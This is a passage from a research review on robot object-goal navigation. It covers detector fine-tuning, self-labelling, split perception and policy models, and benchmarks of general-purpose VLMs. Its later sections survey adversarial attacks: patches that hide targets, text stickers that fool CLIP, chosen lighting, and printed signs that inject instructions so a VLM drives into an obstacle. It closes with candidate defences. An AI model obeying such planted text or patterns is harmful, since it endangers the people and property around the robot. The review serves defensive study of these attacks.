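Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a smaller, more specific set of images, raised Mask R-CNN's success by 6.1 points with one rule and 8.7 with the other. The paper's text gives the first gain as 6.8 points, which doesn't match its table. The three newer versions without fine-tuning all scored within two points of the old Mask R-CNN. If each score comes from the usual 1,000 searches, chance could easily produce differences that small.

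RedNet also beat the newer detectors, even though it was trained on 100,000 views of MP3D buildings and none of Gibson buildings. Training on a different collection of scans therefore seems to help too, although RedNet also has the advantage of using the depth image.

Newer detectors may help more elsewhere. In a smaller test in five HM3D buildings, RF-DETR-Seg reached 52.4%, compared with 47.8% for Mask R-CNN and 48.0% for YOLO11-XL. The test did not include a fine-tuned detector.

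The detector mattered more than the design of the exploration policy. Wang and colleagues trained five policies with different inputs, networks and rewards, and all five scored between 83.4% and 85.2%. The corner rule, which involves no learning, scored 83.8% with the fine-tuned detector.

Fewer false detections account for only part of the gain. In Wang and colleagues' example images, the fine-tuned network also finds a partly hidden chair, a distant toilet and a plant against a distorted background, which are all hard to detect. They don't report how many false stops each detector caused. They also took the fine-tuned network from the earlier system PONI and don't state which Gibson buildings supplied its training images. If the test buildings were among them, the reported gain would be too large.

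Detectors trained on simulated images do badly on real ones, so fine-tuning on scans is the wrong preparation for a real home. A household robot's detector would need labelled photographs of real homes, ideally including the one where it will work.

### Learning from the robot's own exploration

Few owners would label hundreds of photographs of their home, so it would help if the robot could produce the labels itself. Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *SEAL*, developed a way to do this, using the fact that an object keeps its identity when the robot walks around it:

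1. The robot explores. Its policy earns a reward for every voxel in its 3D map that scores above 0.9 for some category, so it learns to look for views that the detector labels confidently.

2. The map keeps each voxel's highest score for each category.

3. Each voxel takes the category with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.9. The system groups neighbouring voxels with the same label into objects, fills small holes and discards specks.

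4. The system projects these objects back into every image the robot took. An image in which the detector missed the couch now has a couch label.

5. The detector trains on the images with their new labels.

One good view of a couch thus provides training labels for all the bad views. But the method can also spread a mistake. Suppose three views of a couch score 0.92, 0.93 and 0.91 for "couch", and a fourth scores 0.97 for "bed". The map keeps the highest-scoring label, so it records the couch as a bed, and all four images then train the detector to call it a bed. Chaplot and Dalal's team acknowledge that the method amplifies high-scoring errors and can't teach the detector about an object it never recognises from any angle.

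On images from Gibson buildings outside the training set, the detector's average precision rose from 34.8 to 40.0 out of 100, without any human labels. When the robot first spent 300 steps exploring each test building, it rose to 41.2. The team then replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 34.8 |
| Full method | 40.0 |
| Random movement instead of the learned exploration | 35.4 |
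| Best of three other exploration methods | 38.9 |
| Training on the detector's own predictions, without the 3D map | 35.4 |

Both the 3D map and purposeful exploration therefore matter. Without the map, training a detector on its own predictions barely improved it. These tests measured only detection, so they don't show how much the map or the exploration contributes to navigation.

The team tested navigation by putting the retrained detector into SemExp. On Gibson, success rose from 54.4% to 61.1% and SPL from 19.9% to 32.3%. After the agent explored the test buildings, they reached 62.7% and 33.1%. The baseline may be too low, though. Its scores were published in 2020, and Wang and colleagues list SemExp on Gibson at 65.7% success and 33.9% SPL, better than either retrained version. Some of the gain could therefore come from other differences between versions of the software. The detection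 results don't have this problem, because every detector labelled the same images.

*Interactive Semantic Map Representation for Skill-based Visual Object Navigation* (Zemskova, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) describes SkillTron, a later system that adjusts its segmentation model during the search. The true error is unknown in a new building, so SkillTron uses a predicted error to update the model's weights. It succeeded in 59.0% of searches in an HM3D competition test, but that score doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

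### Letting the policy practise on errors

A policy can also learn to handle wrong labels if its training includes some. *Skill Fusion in Hybrid Robotic Framework for Visual Object Goal Navigation* (Staroverov, Muravyev et al., 2023) presents an early example, a system called SkillFusion. It uses one skill to explore until the target appears and another to drive to the target and stop. Each skill has a hand-programmed and a learned version, and the system switches between them during the search.

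According to Prasanna and colleagues' survey, the learned goal-reaching skill was trained with 20% noise in its object labels. It also has a "not sure" action, which sends the robot back to exploring. SkillTron uses the same action when a candidate turns out to be false as the robot gets closer.

The label noise and the "not sure" action are probably useful only in combination. With perfect labels, every candidate is the target, so a policy would gain nothing by choosing "not sure" and would learn to ignore it. When some candidates in training are false, stopping at every one lowers the reward, so the policy has an incentive to learn which ones to abandon.

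SkillFusion has a perception gap of 10.0 points, the smallest of the ten that Prasanna and colleagues collected. This is encouraging, but we can't attribute it to noisy training, because SkillFusion also merges detections over time and its score comes from different buildings than most of the others. A fair test would be to train the same policy with and without noise, then run both versions with the same detector.

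The kind of noise in the training detections should matter as much as the amount. Random errors that disappear by the next frame might only teach a policy to wait. To prepare the policy for look-alike objects, the errors would have to persist across frames, and the simplest way to get such errors is to use a real detector during training.

SemExp was trained with its own detector, but its perception gap is still 18.7 points. Training on real detection errors couldn't help much because the learned part of its policy only chooses where to explore, not when to stop. CLOSER's verifier was trained on a detector's actual candidates and does control when the robot stops.

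### Why end-to-end policies stop in the wrong place

An end-to-end policy must learn when to stop, but each demonstration gives it very little practice at stopping. *StopWatch* investigates this problem by training two versions of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to imitate a program that explores a building and stops at the target. One version received only camera images and its own past actions. The other also received a short text at every step with the correct list of objects in view and the correct distance to the target. The paper calls this information "grounding".

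Both versions then ran 3,000 searches for categories that had never been targets in training. The team counted a robot as reaching its target if it came within 0.25 m of a spot with a clear view of the target.

| Outcome | Camera images only | With ground-truth text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 52.3% | 89.3% |
| Reached the target, then stopped somewhere else | 6.1% | 0% |
| Reached the target, then ran out of steps | 17.9% | 4.6% |
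| Never reached it, stopped somewhere else | 16.9% | 0% |
| Never reached it, ran out of steps | 6.8% | 6.1% |

The camera-only policy reached the target in 76% of searches but succeeded in only 52%. The robot stopped in the wrong place in 23.0% of searches (the second and fourth rows combined), and it reached the target but then ran out of steps in 17.9%. *StopWatch* emphasises the robots that arrive and don't stop, although stops in the wrong place were more common. The counts don't separate stops at look-alikes from stops too far from a real target.

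Correct text eliminated wrong stops and raised the share of searches that reached the target from 76% to 94%. Part of that increase probably comes from searches that would otherwise have stopped early at the wrong place.

The training method helps explain the failures. Exploring is much the same whether the target is a bed or a vase, so the policy can apply what it has learned to a new category. But stopping requires recognising the target, and each demonstration contains only one stop. Demonstrations in the final system's full training set average about 80 frames, so roughly one action in 80 teaches the policy when to stop, and only for the training categories.

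### Giving perception its own model

The team trains one model to describe what is in view and another to act on the description. The 4-billion-parameter perception model receives recent images and the target's name. It lists up to 16 categories of object in view and, if the target is among them, puts its distance in one of five ranges, from under 0.5 m to over 4 m. The 2-billion-parameter policy takes this text and up to 500 past images as input and chooses the next move.

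The simulator's labels provide the correct text for every training frame, so each demonstration gives the perception model about 80 examples, although it contains only one stop. The text also lists objects that aren't targets, which teaches the model about categories it may have to search for later. Training the two models took about 1,030 hours on data-centre graphics cards.

The next table shows what the separate parts contribute, on searches with corrected labels.

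| Version | Familiar categories | Unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| One model writes the text and acts | 64.4% | 50.7% |
| Separate perception model, distance only | 73.4% | 60.1% |
| Separate perception model, object list only | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Separate perception model, both | 77.6% | 69.6% |
| Ground-truth text | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The full system improved on the policy without text by 6 points for unfamiliar categories. This is a far smaller gain than the 37 points from correct text in the earlier experiment, because the perception model makes mistakes. (The policy without text scored higher here than in that experiment partly because the team had removed searches with faulty labels.)

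A single model that wrote the text and then acted performed worse than a model with no text. It also reported only 70.0% of visible targets, compared with 77.9% for the separate model.

The policy did almost as well on unfamiliar categories as on familiar ones when given ground-truth text, but 8 points worse when given predicted text, so almost all of the difficulty with unfamiliar objects comes from recognising them and judging their distance. Correcting only the distances of targets that the perception model had correctly detected raised success from 69.6% to 78.6%. Correcting the object lists as well raised it to 91.6%.

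The gap is much smaller for common objects. On the corrected six-category HM3D test, the system scored 83.6% with its own perception and 90.4% with ground-truth text. On an MP3D test with 62 target names, it scored 49.9% and 74.0%.

*StopWatch* and LightNav-0, the strongest end-to-end system it was compared with, reached the target about equally often. Once there, *StopWatch* succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% for LightNav-0. In one search for a flower vase, both robots came within 0.25 m of it. The *StopWatch* robot stopped there at step 60, while LightNav-0 turned away and stopped 7.4 m from the vase at step 280.

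In most of the remaining failures, the robot stopped without ever having reached the target. This happened in 427 of 2,309 searches (18.5%). In one, the perception model reported a book less than 0.5 m away when no book was in view, and the robot stopped 13.2 m from the nearest one. With ground-truth text, the number of such failures fell to 51.

The *StopWatch* policy still learns from perfect labels, so, as usual, a report of a book half a metre away is always true in training but can be false in deployment. A policy trained on the perception model's actual reports might learn to wait for several consistent reports before stopping, but the published comparisons don't include such a policy.

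### Swapping the perception model

Because the two models communicate through text, the team could replace the perception model without retraining the policy. They tried three general-purpose VLMs that had not been trained for this task. In these runs, the simulator supplied the distance whenever the model correctly reported the target, which raised the original system's score from 69.6% to 78.6%.

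| Perception model | Visible targets reported | Accuracy of the object list (F1) | Search success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2% | 48.6 | 66.0% | 1.0 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8 | 72.9% | 6.4 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6 | 81.4% | 9.3 to 16.6 s |
| *StopWatch*'s own | 77.9% | 71.3 | 78.6% | 1.0 s |

F1 combines the share of reported objects that are really there ($P$) with the share of real objects that the model reports ($R$).

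$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that reports every real object and an equal number of false ones has $R = 1$ and $P = 0.5$, for a score of 0.67, or 67 on the table's scale.

GPT-6 Luna and the untrained Qwen model found more of the visible targets than *StopWatch*'s own model, but the robot succeeded less often with either of those models. *StopWatch* attributes this to false detections, whose harm outweighed the benefit of finding more targets. This fits the general pattern that a missed detection does less harm than a false one.

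GPT-6 Astra came out ahead because it missed very few targets, mostly because it was better at recognising small objects. F1 can't explain why Astra did so much better than Luna, since their F1 scores are almost equal. F1 covers every object in view, but only false reports of the target can cause a false stop. It also counts a detection as false if the model uses a name that isn't among the simulator's labels, which would penalise models that never trained on those labels. The number of false target reports per search would be a better guide.

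Astra is too slow to use in this way. At 9.3 seconds per step, a search that uses all 500 steps would take about 78 minutes, compared with about 8 minutes for *StopWatch*'s own model.

### General-purpose models as navigators

Another option is to replace the trained policy with a general-purpose model that runs the whole search. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model can request a single camera image, tilt the camera, or order a series of moves. After moving, it has to request a new image to see the result. It can check a suspected bed any number of times and from any position, without a pre-programmed checking routine.

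The table gives the success rates over 100 searches on each test. The second number in each cell also counts a stop more than 1 m from an accepted standing point as a success if the target appeared in one of the last three images.

| Model | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% / 69% | 68% / 75% | 41% / 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% / 73% | 69% / 74% | 46% / 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% / 78% | 65% / 83% | 46% / 74% |
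| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% / 77% | 68% / 72% | 53% / 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% / 82% | 77% / 85% | 52% / 74% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 61% / 81% | 67% / 75% | 51% / 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 63% / 77% | 73% / 80% | 52% / 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% / 84% | 84% / 89% | 60% / 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75% / 87% | 85% / 90% | 55% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% / 86% | 86% / 90% | 63% / 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% / 90% | 89% / 96% | 62% / 86% |
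| GPT-6 Astra | 81% / 94% | 91% / 95% | 66% / 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 92% | 88% / 92% | 69% / 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% / 93% | 87% / 91% | 63% / 85% |
| Human tester | 85% / 97% | 89% / 93% | 71% / 85% |

The best trained system in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, VLingNav, scored 79.1%, 83.0% and 58.9% on the full versions of the three tests. The strongest general-purpose models scored higher on all three, but they ran only 100 searches per test and may have been allowed to stop farther from the target. Zhou and colleagues also can't rule out that the companies trained their models on these tests.

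Recognition no longer seems to be the main weakness of the best models. Sixteen of Opus 5.5's failures were unfinished searches, and five were wrong targets. Two other targets were unreachable, and one had a disputable category. In the remaining failures, the target was in view.

A wider check covered 953 stops in 48 runs, all more than 1 m from an accepted standing point. Opus 5.5, used as a judge, labeled the target as visible in the final images of 699 stops, absent in 129, and uncertain in 125. If each run consisted of the usual 100 searches, the robot stopped with no target in view in 2.7% to 5.3% of searches, depending on how many of the uncertain stops are counted. Some of the 699 could still be false stops, because a robot searching for a bed may stop at a sofa with the real bed in the background.

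In *StopWatch*, by contrast, a single model that both perceived and acted did worse than two separate ones. Training may explain the difference. The *StopWatch* models are small and learned to navigate by imitation, which can damage a model's general knowledge of what things look like. Zhou and colleagues tested general-purpose models without further training. Separating perception from action may therefore help small trained policies but be unnecessary for the strongest general models.

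Zhou and colleagues' comparison of control methods is consistent with this. They placed the same models inside two navigation systems with a fixed sequence of steps and tested them on a different task, following written directions. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 46% when it directed itself to 49% and 54% in the two systems, but Opus 5.5's fell from 82% to 65% and 69%. No one has tested whether a fixed routine for checking candidates would similarly limit a strong model in ObjectNav.

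Speed and cost are less of an obstacle than they were. On the direction-following task, a typical run took 66 seconds and cost $0.14 with Opus 5.5, compared with 3.8 minutes and $0.70 with Opus 5. One reason is that the model can issue several moves at once, so it doesn't have to process an image at every step as Astra did in *StopWatch*.

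## Deliberate attacks on the robot's object recognition

A person can also cause detection errors on purpose by sticking a printed pattern on an object or leaving an altered object where the robot will see it. To make such a pattern, which researchers call adversarial, a program adjusts the pattern's colours until the vision model gives the wrong answer. A person may notice only that the object looks oddly coloured.

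A natural recognition error often depends on the viewing angle, so views from other angles can correct it. An attacker can test an adversarial pattern from many angles and keep the changes that fool the detector from most of them. The same error then appears in most views, so averaging across them doesn't remove it. A few natural look-alikes happen to cause equally persistent errors.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested patches meant to hide a television from Mask R-CNN. The detector missed the television in 19% of views without a patch, 74% with a patch designed from one viewpoint, 89% with a patch designed from twenty, and 98% when the team also adjusted the patch's transparency. The paper reports that these figures come from 100 new views, but the percentages only fit a total of 121, so they probably include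 the twenty design views. This hardly affects the result for the best patch, because the detector found the television in only two of the 121 views.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used printed signs to mislead a vision-language model that chose where a drone should land. Signs designed for a single image worked on 84% of the images they were made for but only 48% of new ones. Signs designed for several images at once worked on 73% of the images they were made for and 71% of new ones.

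### What an attacker wants and needs

An attacker could have several aims:

- Create a false target, so that the robot stops at the wrong object.

- Hide the real target, so that the robot passes it and runs out of steps.

- Waste the robot's time with detours, even if it eventually succeeds.

Some attacks bypass object recognition and push an end-to-end policy directly into stopping or turning.

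The attacker also needs some access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have a copy of the network and can calculate how each change of colour affects its output. In a black-box attack, they see only the outputs and must find a pattern by trial and error. An attack that uses a printed word may require even less access, because the attacker only needs to guess what the robot will be looking for.

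Attacks also differ in the access they require. Anyone who can visit the building can leave a sticker, but some methods also need a detailed 3D model of the rooms. Others change the camera images inside the robot. An attacker who can do that has already broken into the robot's software and may be able to do worse things than fool its object recognition.

### Attacks in simulated buildings

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of this kind. Its robots had to find an object in a simulated house and answer a question about it. When the researchers altered the surface patterns of nearby furniture, the share of correct answers fell from 40–50% to 3–6%. It stayed below 9% when the robot started from a different place and saw the furniture from other angles. Another set of patterns made the robot stop early. On the longest routes, the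 robot normally ended 1.86 m closer to the target than it had started, but with the altered furniture it ended only 0.10 m closer.

Chen and Tu's team tested a white-box attack that hides target objects from the robot's detector during ObjectNav. The robot was a modular system with Mask R-CNN, and the team used one HM3D building for each object category.

| Target | Success without patch | Success with patch | SPL without patch | SPL with patch |
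|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 60% | 63% | 15% |
| Plant | 94% | 63% | 27% | 8% |
| Bed | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Chair | 100% | 83% | 65% | 47% |
| Sofa | 100% | 79% | 57% | 42% |
| Toilet | 81% | 56% | 43% | 27% |
| Average | 95% | 72% | 52% | 31% |

The paper describes 100 searches per category, but the exact percentages fit much smaller numbers of searches, such as 16 for the toilet. If there were 16, the patch reduced successes from 13 to 9, and part of that drop could be chance.

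The robot still found the television in 60% of searches, even though the detector missed it in 98% of views. One reason may be that the robot sees the television in many frames and needs only one detection. The patch also looked different in Habitat, which can't render transparent materials. Even when the search succeeded, the patch made the robot's route much less direct, reducing the average SPL from 0.63 to about 0.25.

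In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) altered one piece of furniture to control a robot that was following written directions. The robot stopped beside it in 76% of runs, compared with 1% when the furniture was unaltered. On a set of longer routes, the rate rose only from 14% to 25%. Another version of the attack was meant to send the robot to a place the attacker had chosen. The robot arrived there in 22% of runs, up from 4%, and its success at following its real directions fell from 82% to 54%. The attacker needed both the robot's neural network and a 3D model of the building.

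A much simpler way to make a false target is to write the target's name on a sticker. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed such a sticker on the route of a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. The robot used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and CLIP tends to respond to words written in the image. In 40 of 59 searches, the robot picked up the wrong object, which was the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three.

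The robot's map kept the error, as SemExp's does. In several searches, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then returned to the position it had recorded. The 68% rate applies only to tasks the robot could already do, because the 59 searches were the only ones out of 1,199 in which it could normally pick up the right object and carry it to its destination. Iranmanesh and Liu had added CLIP to the robot for this experiment. They say that its original detector, DETIC, is not vulnerable to written words because of its design, but they report no test of this.

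### Random changes and chosen ones

Navigation systems can also fail without a deliberate attack. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) added random corruptions to the camera images and movements of simulated robots, and some standard systems did much worse or failed altogether. *NavTrust* (2026) extended these tests to depth images and written instructions, and found large drops in performance in seven newer systems.

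Random corruption may spoil a frame that doesn't matter, whereas an attacker can search for the most harmful change. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, compared the two by changing only the brightness of the lights in simulated houses. The table shows, for two end-to-end policies, the share of otherwise successful ObjectNav searches that failed.

| Lighting | SPOC | FLaRe |
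|---|---|---|
| Random constant level | 23% | 12% |
| Chosen constant level | 60% | 47% |
| Chosen level, switched on and off at random times | 86% | 48% |
| Chosen level, switched on and off at chosen times | 96% | 53% |

When the attacker chose the switching times, SPOC's average search took 234 steps instead of 115. Most of the damage to SPOC came from the brightness level and the switching itself, since choosing the times well added only ten points. To choose them, the attacker must also know the robot's position and test its response at every step.

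Chosen lighting caused more failures than random lighting partly because the attack had more attempts. The random test tried one lighting level per search, while the attack tried several and counted as successful once any level made the robot fail. If each random level had an independent 23% chance of causing a failure, four attempts would cause at least one failure in 65% of searches. The percentages also imply that the number of searches that succeeded without an attack differed between tests, which suggests that the same search can succeed once and fail the next time under unchanged lighting. Some of the failures might therefore have happened without an attack.

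*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked MapGPT, a navigation system in which a VLM follows written directions, by adding a haze-like pattern to every camera frame. Among the runs MapGPT would normally complete, 66% failed when the VLM was Qwen3-VL and 87% when it was GPT-4V. An older system without a large language model failed in 50%. In a smaller test on the older system, the full method caused failure in 48% of runs, compared with 23% for patterns found by random search.

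This attack is more useful as a stress test than as an example of a likely crime, because the attacker must control the camera images and rehearse the same route an average of about 70 times. GPT-4V is also an old model. None of these experiments tested the general-purpose models that now match people at ObjectNav, so we don't know how well those models resist such attacks.

### Attacks on physical robots

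The strongest physical evidence of attacks on VLM-based navigation comes from signs that Burbano's team designed. A small robotic vehicle should have stopped for an obstacle, but a printed sign carried an instruction to proceed. The table shows how often the VLM made the wrong decision.

| VLM | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

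The team scored the model's decisions on photographs from the robot's camera, taken under varied lighting and with the obstacle in different positions. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. This was a wrong driving decision, not a false detection of a target. The experiment closest to ObjectNav was a simulation in which a drone's tracking system had to find a particular police force's car. A sign on a civilian car led the system to accept that car as the target.

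*Beyond the Patch* (2026) used a specially patterned object to draw a robot arm's gripper towards it, and tested whether patterns designed in simulation also worked in the real world. The attack remained effective when the object moved or when other things hid 40% to 70% of it.

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a planted object makes a physical robot stop at the wrong target in ObjectNav. Chen and Yang's teams worked only in simulation, and a pattern that depends on exact colours may not work when printed and seen under real lighting. The patterns in Liu and Huang's study lost some of their effect when a different program rendered the same houses. A written sign is probably less sensitive to such changes, because it only has to be legible.

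### Which defences should help

Few teams have tested defences on robots that navigate. According to *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025), much of the work on defending against patches deals with ordinary images and was not designed for robots.

One defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. In Liu and Huang's study, it raised the share of correct answers under attack from 6% to 24%. Training on random noise raised it only to 8%, so preparing the robot for accidental errors gave little protection against deliberate attacks. Even 24% was far below the 40% to 50% that the original robot achieved without an attack.

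*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested three defenses against attacks that use written signs: a defensive prompt, a two-stage check and a filter that masks text in the image. The task was sorting objects, not searching a building. VLMs differed both in how often they detected a planted note and in how often they followed it after detecting it. A text filter can hide text the robot needs, such as a room number or the label on a bottle.

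The remedies for natural errors remain untested against planted objects in ObjectNav, so their value has to be inferred from these experiments.

**Combining views** should help against a pattern that works from only a few angles, but not against one designed to work from many. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a robot-planning system outside navigation. A monitor reliably flagged a single faked camera frame but missed about half of the attacks that stayed consistent over time.

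Stricter merging can even help an attacker who wants to hide the target. If the detector finds the patched television in 1.65% of views, a robot with five independent views would find it 8% of the time if it accepts a single detection, but only 0.3% of the time if it requires two. Without the patch, a robot that requires two detections would still find the television 99% of the time.

**A second model** should help most if it recognises objects in a different way. A sticker that misleads CLIP might not affect a detector trained on outlined photographs to recognise a fixed list of categories, and a colour pattern designed for that detector might not affect a VLM. Requiring both models to agree would then block either kind of false target. Two similar models would offer less protection, since the patterns that Liu and Huang's team designed for one robot also worked on three related ones. An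 attacker who knows about both models could also try to fool both. To recover a hidden target, the second model has to search the images itself, not just check the detector's candidates.

**Geometry checks** use the depth camera, which printed patterns mostly don't affect. A sticker bearing the word "cup" and a poster of a bed are both flat, unlike a bed's reflection in a mirror, which appears to have depth, so checking size and shape should reject the sticker and the poster. The check would be much weaker against a sofa disguised as a bed, because the two can be similar in size. It also can't recover a target that the detector never reports.

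**A closer look** could strengthen the attack. In Yang's experiments, the robot followed the attacker's route more closely when the altered object filled more of its view. Iranmanesh and Liu's sticker failed mainly when the robot saw it at a poor angle or partly hidden, so a better view would probably have made the attack more reliable. They suggest running the classifier again just before the robot picks something up, but the sticker was still in view then, so the same classifier would probably have made the same mistake.
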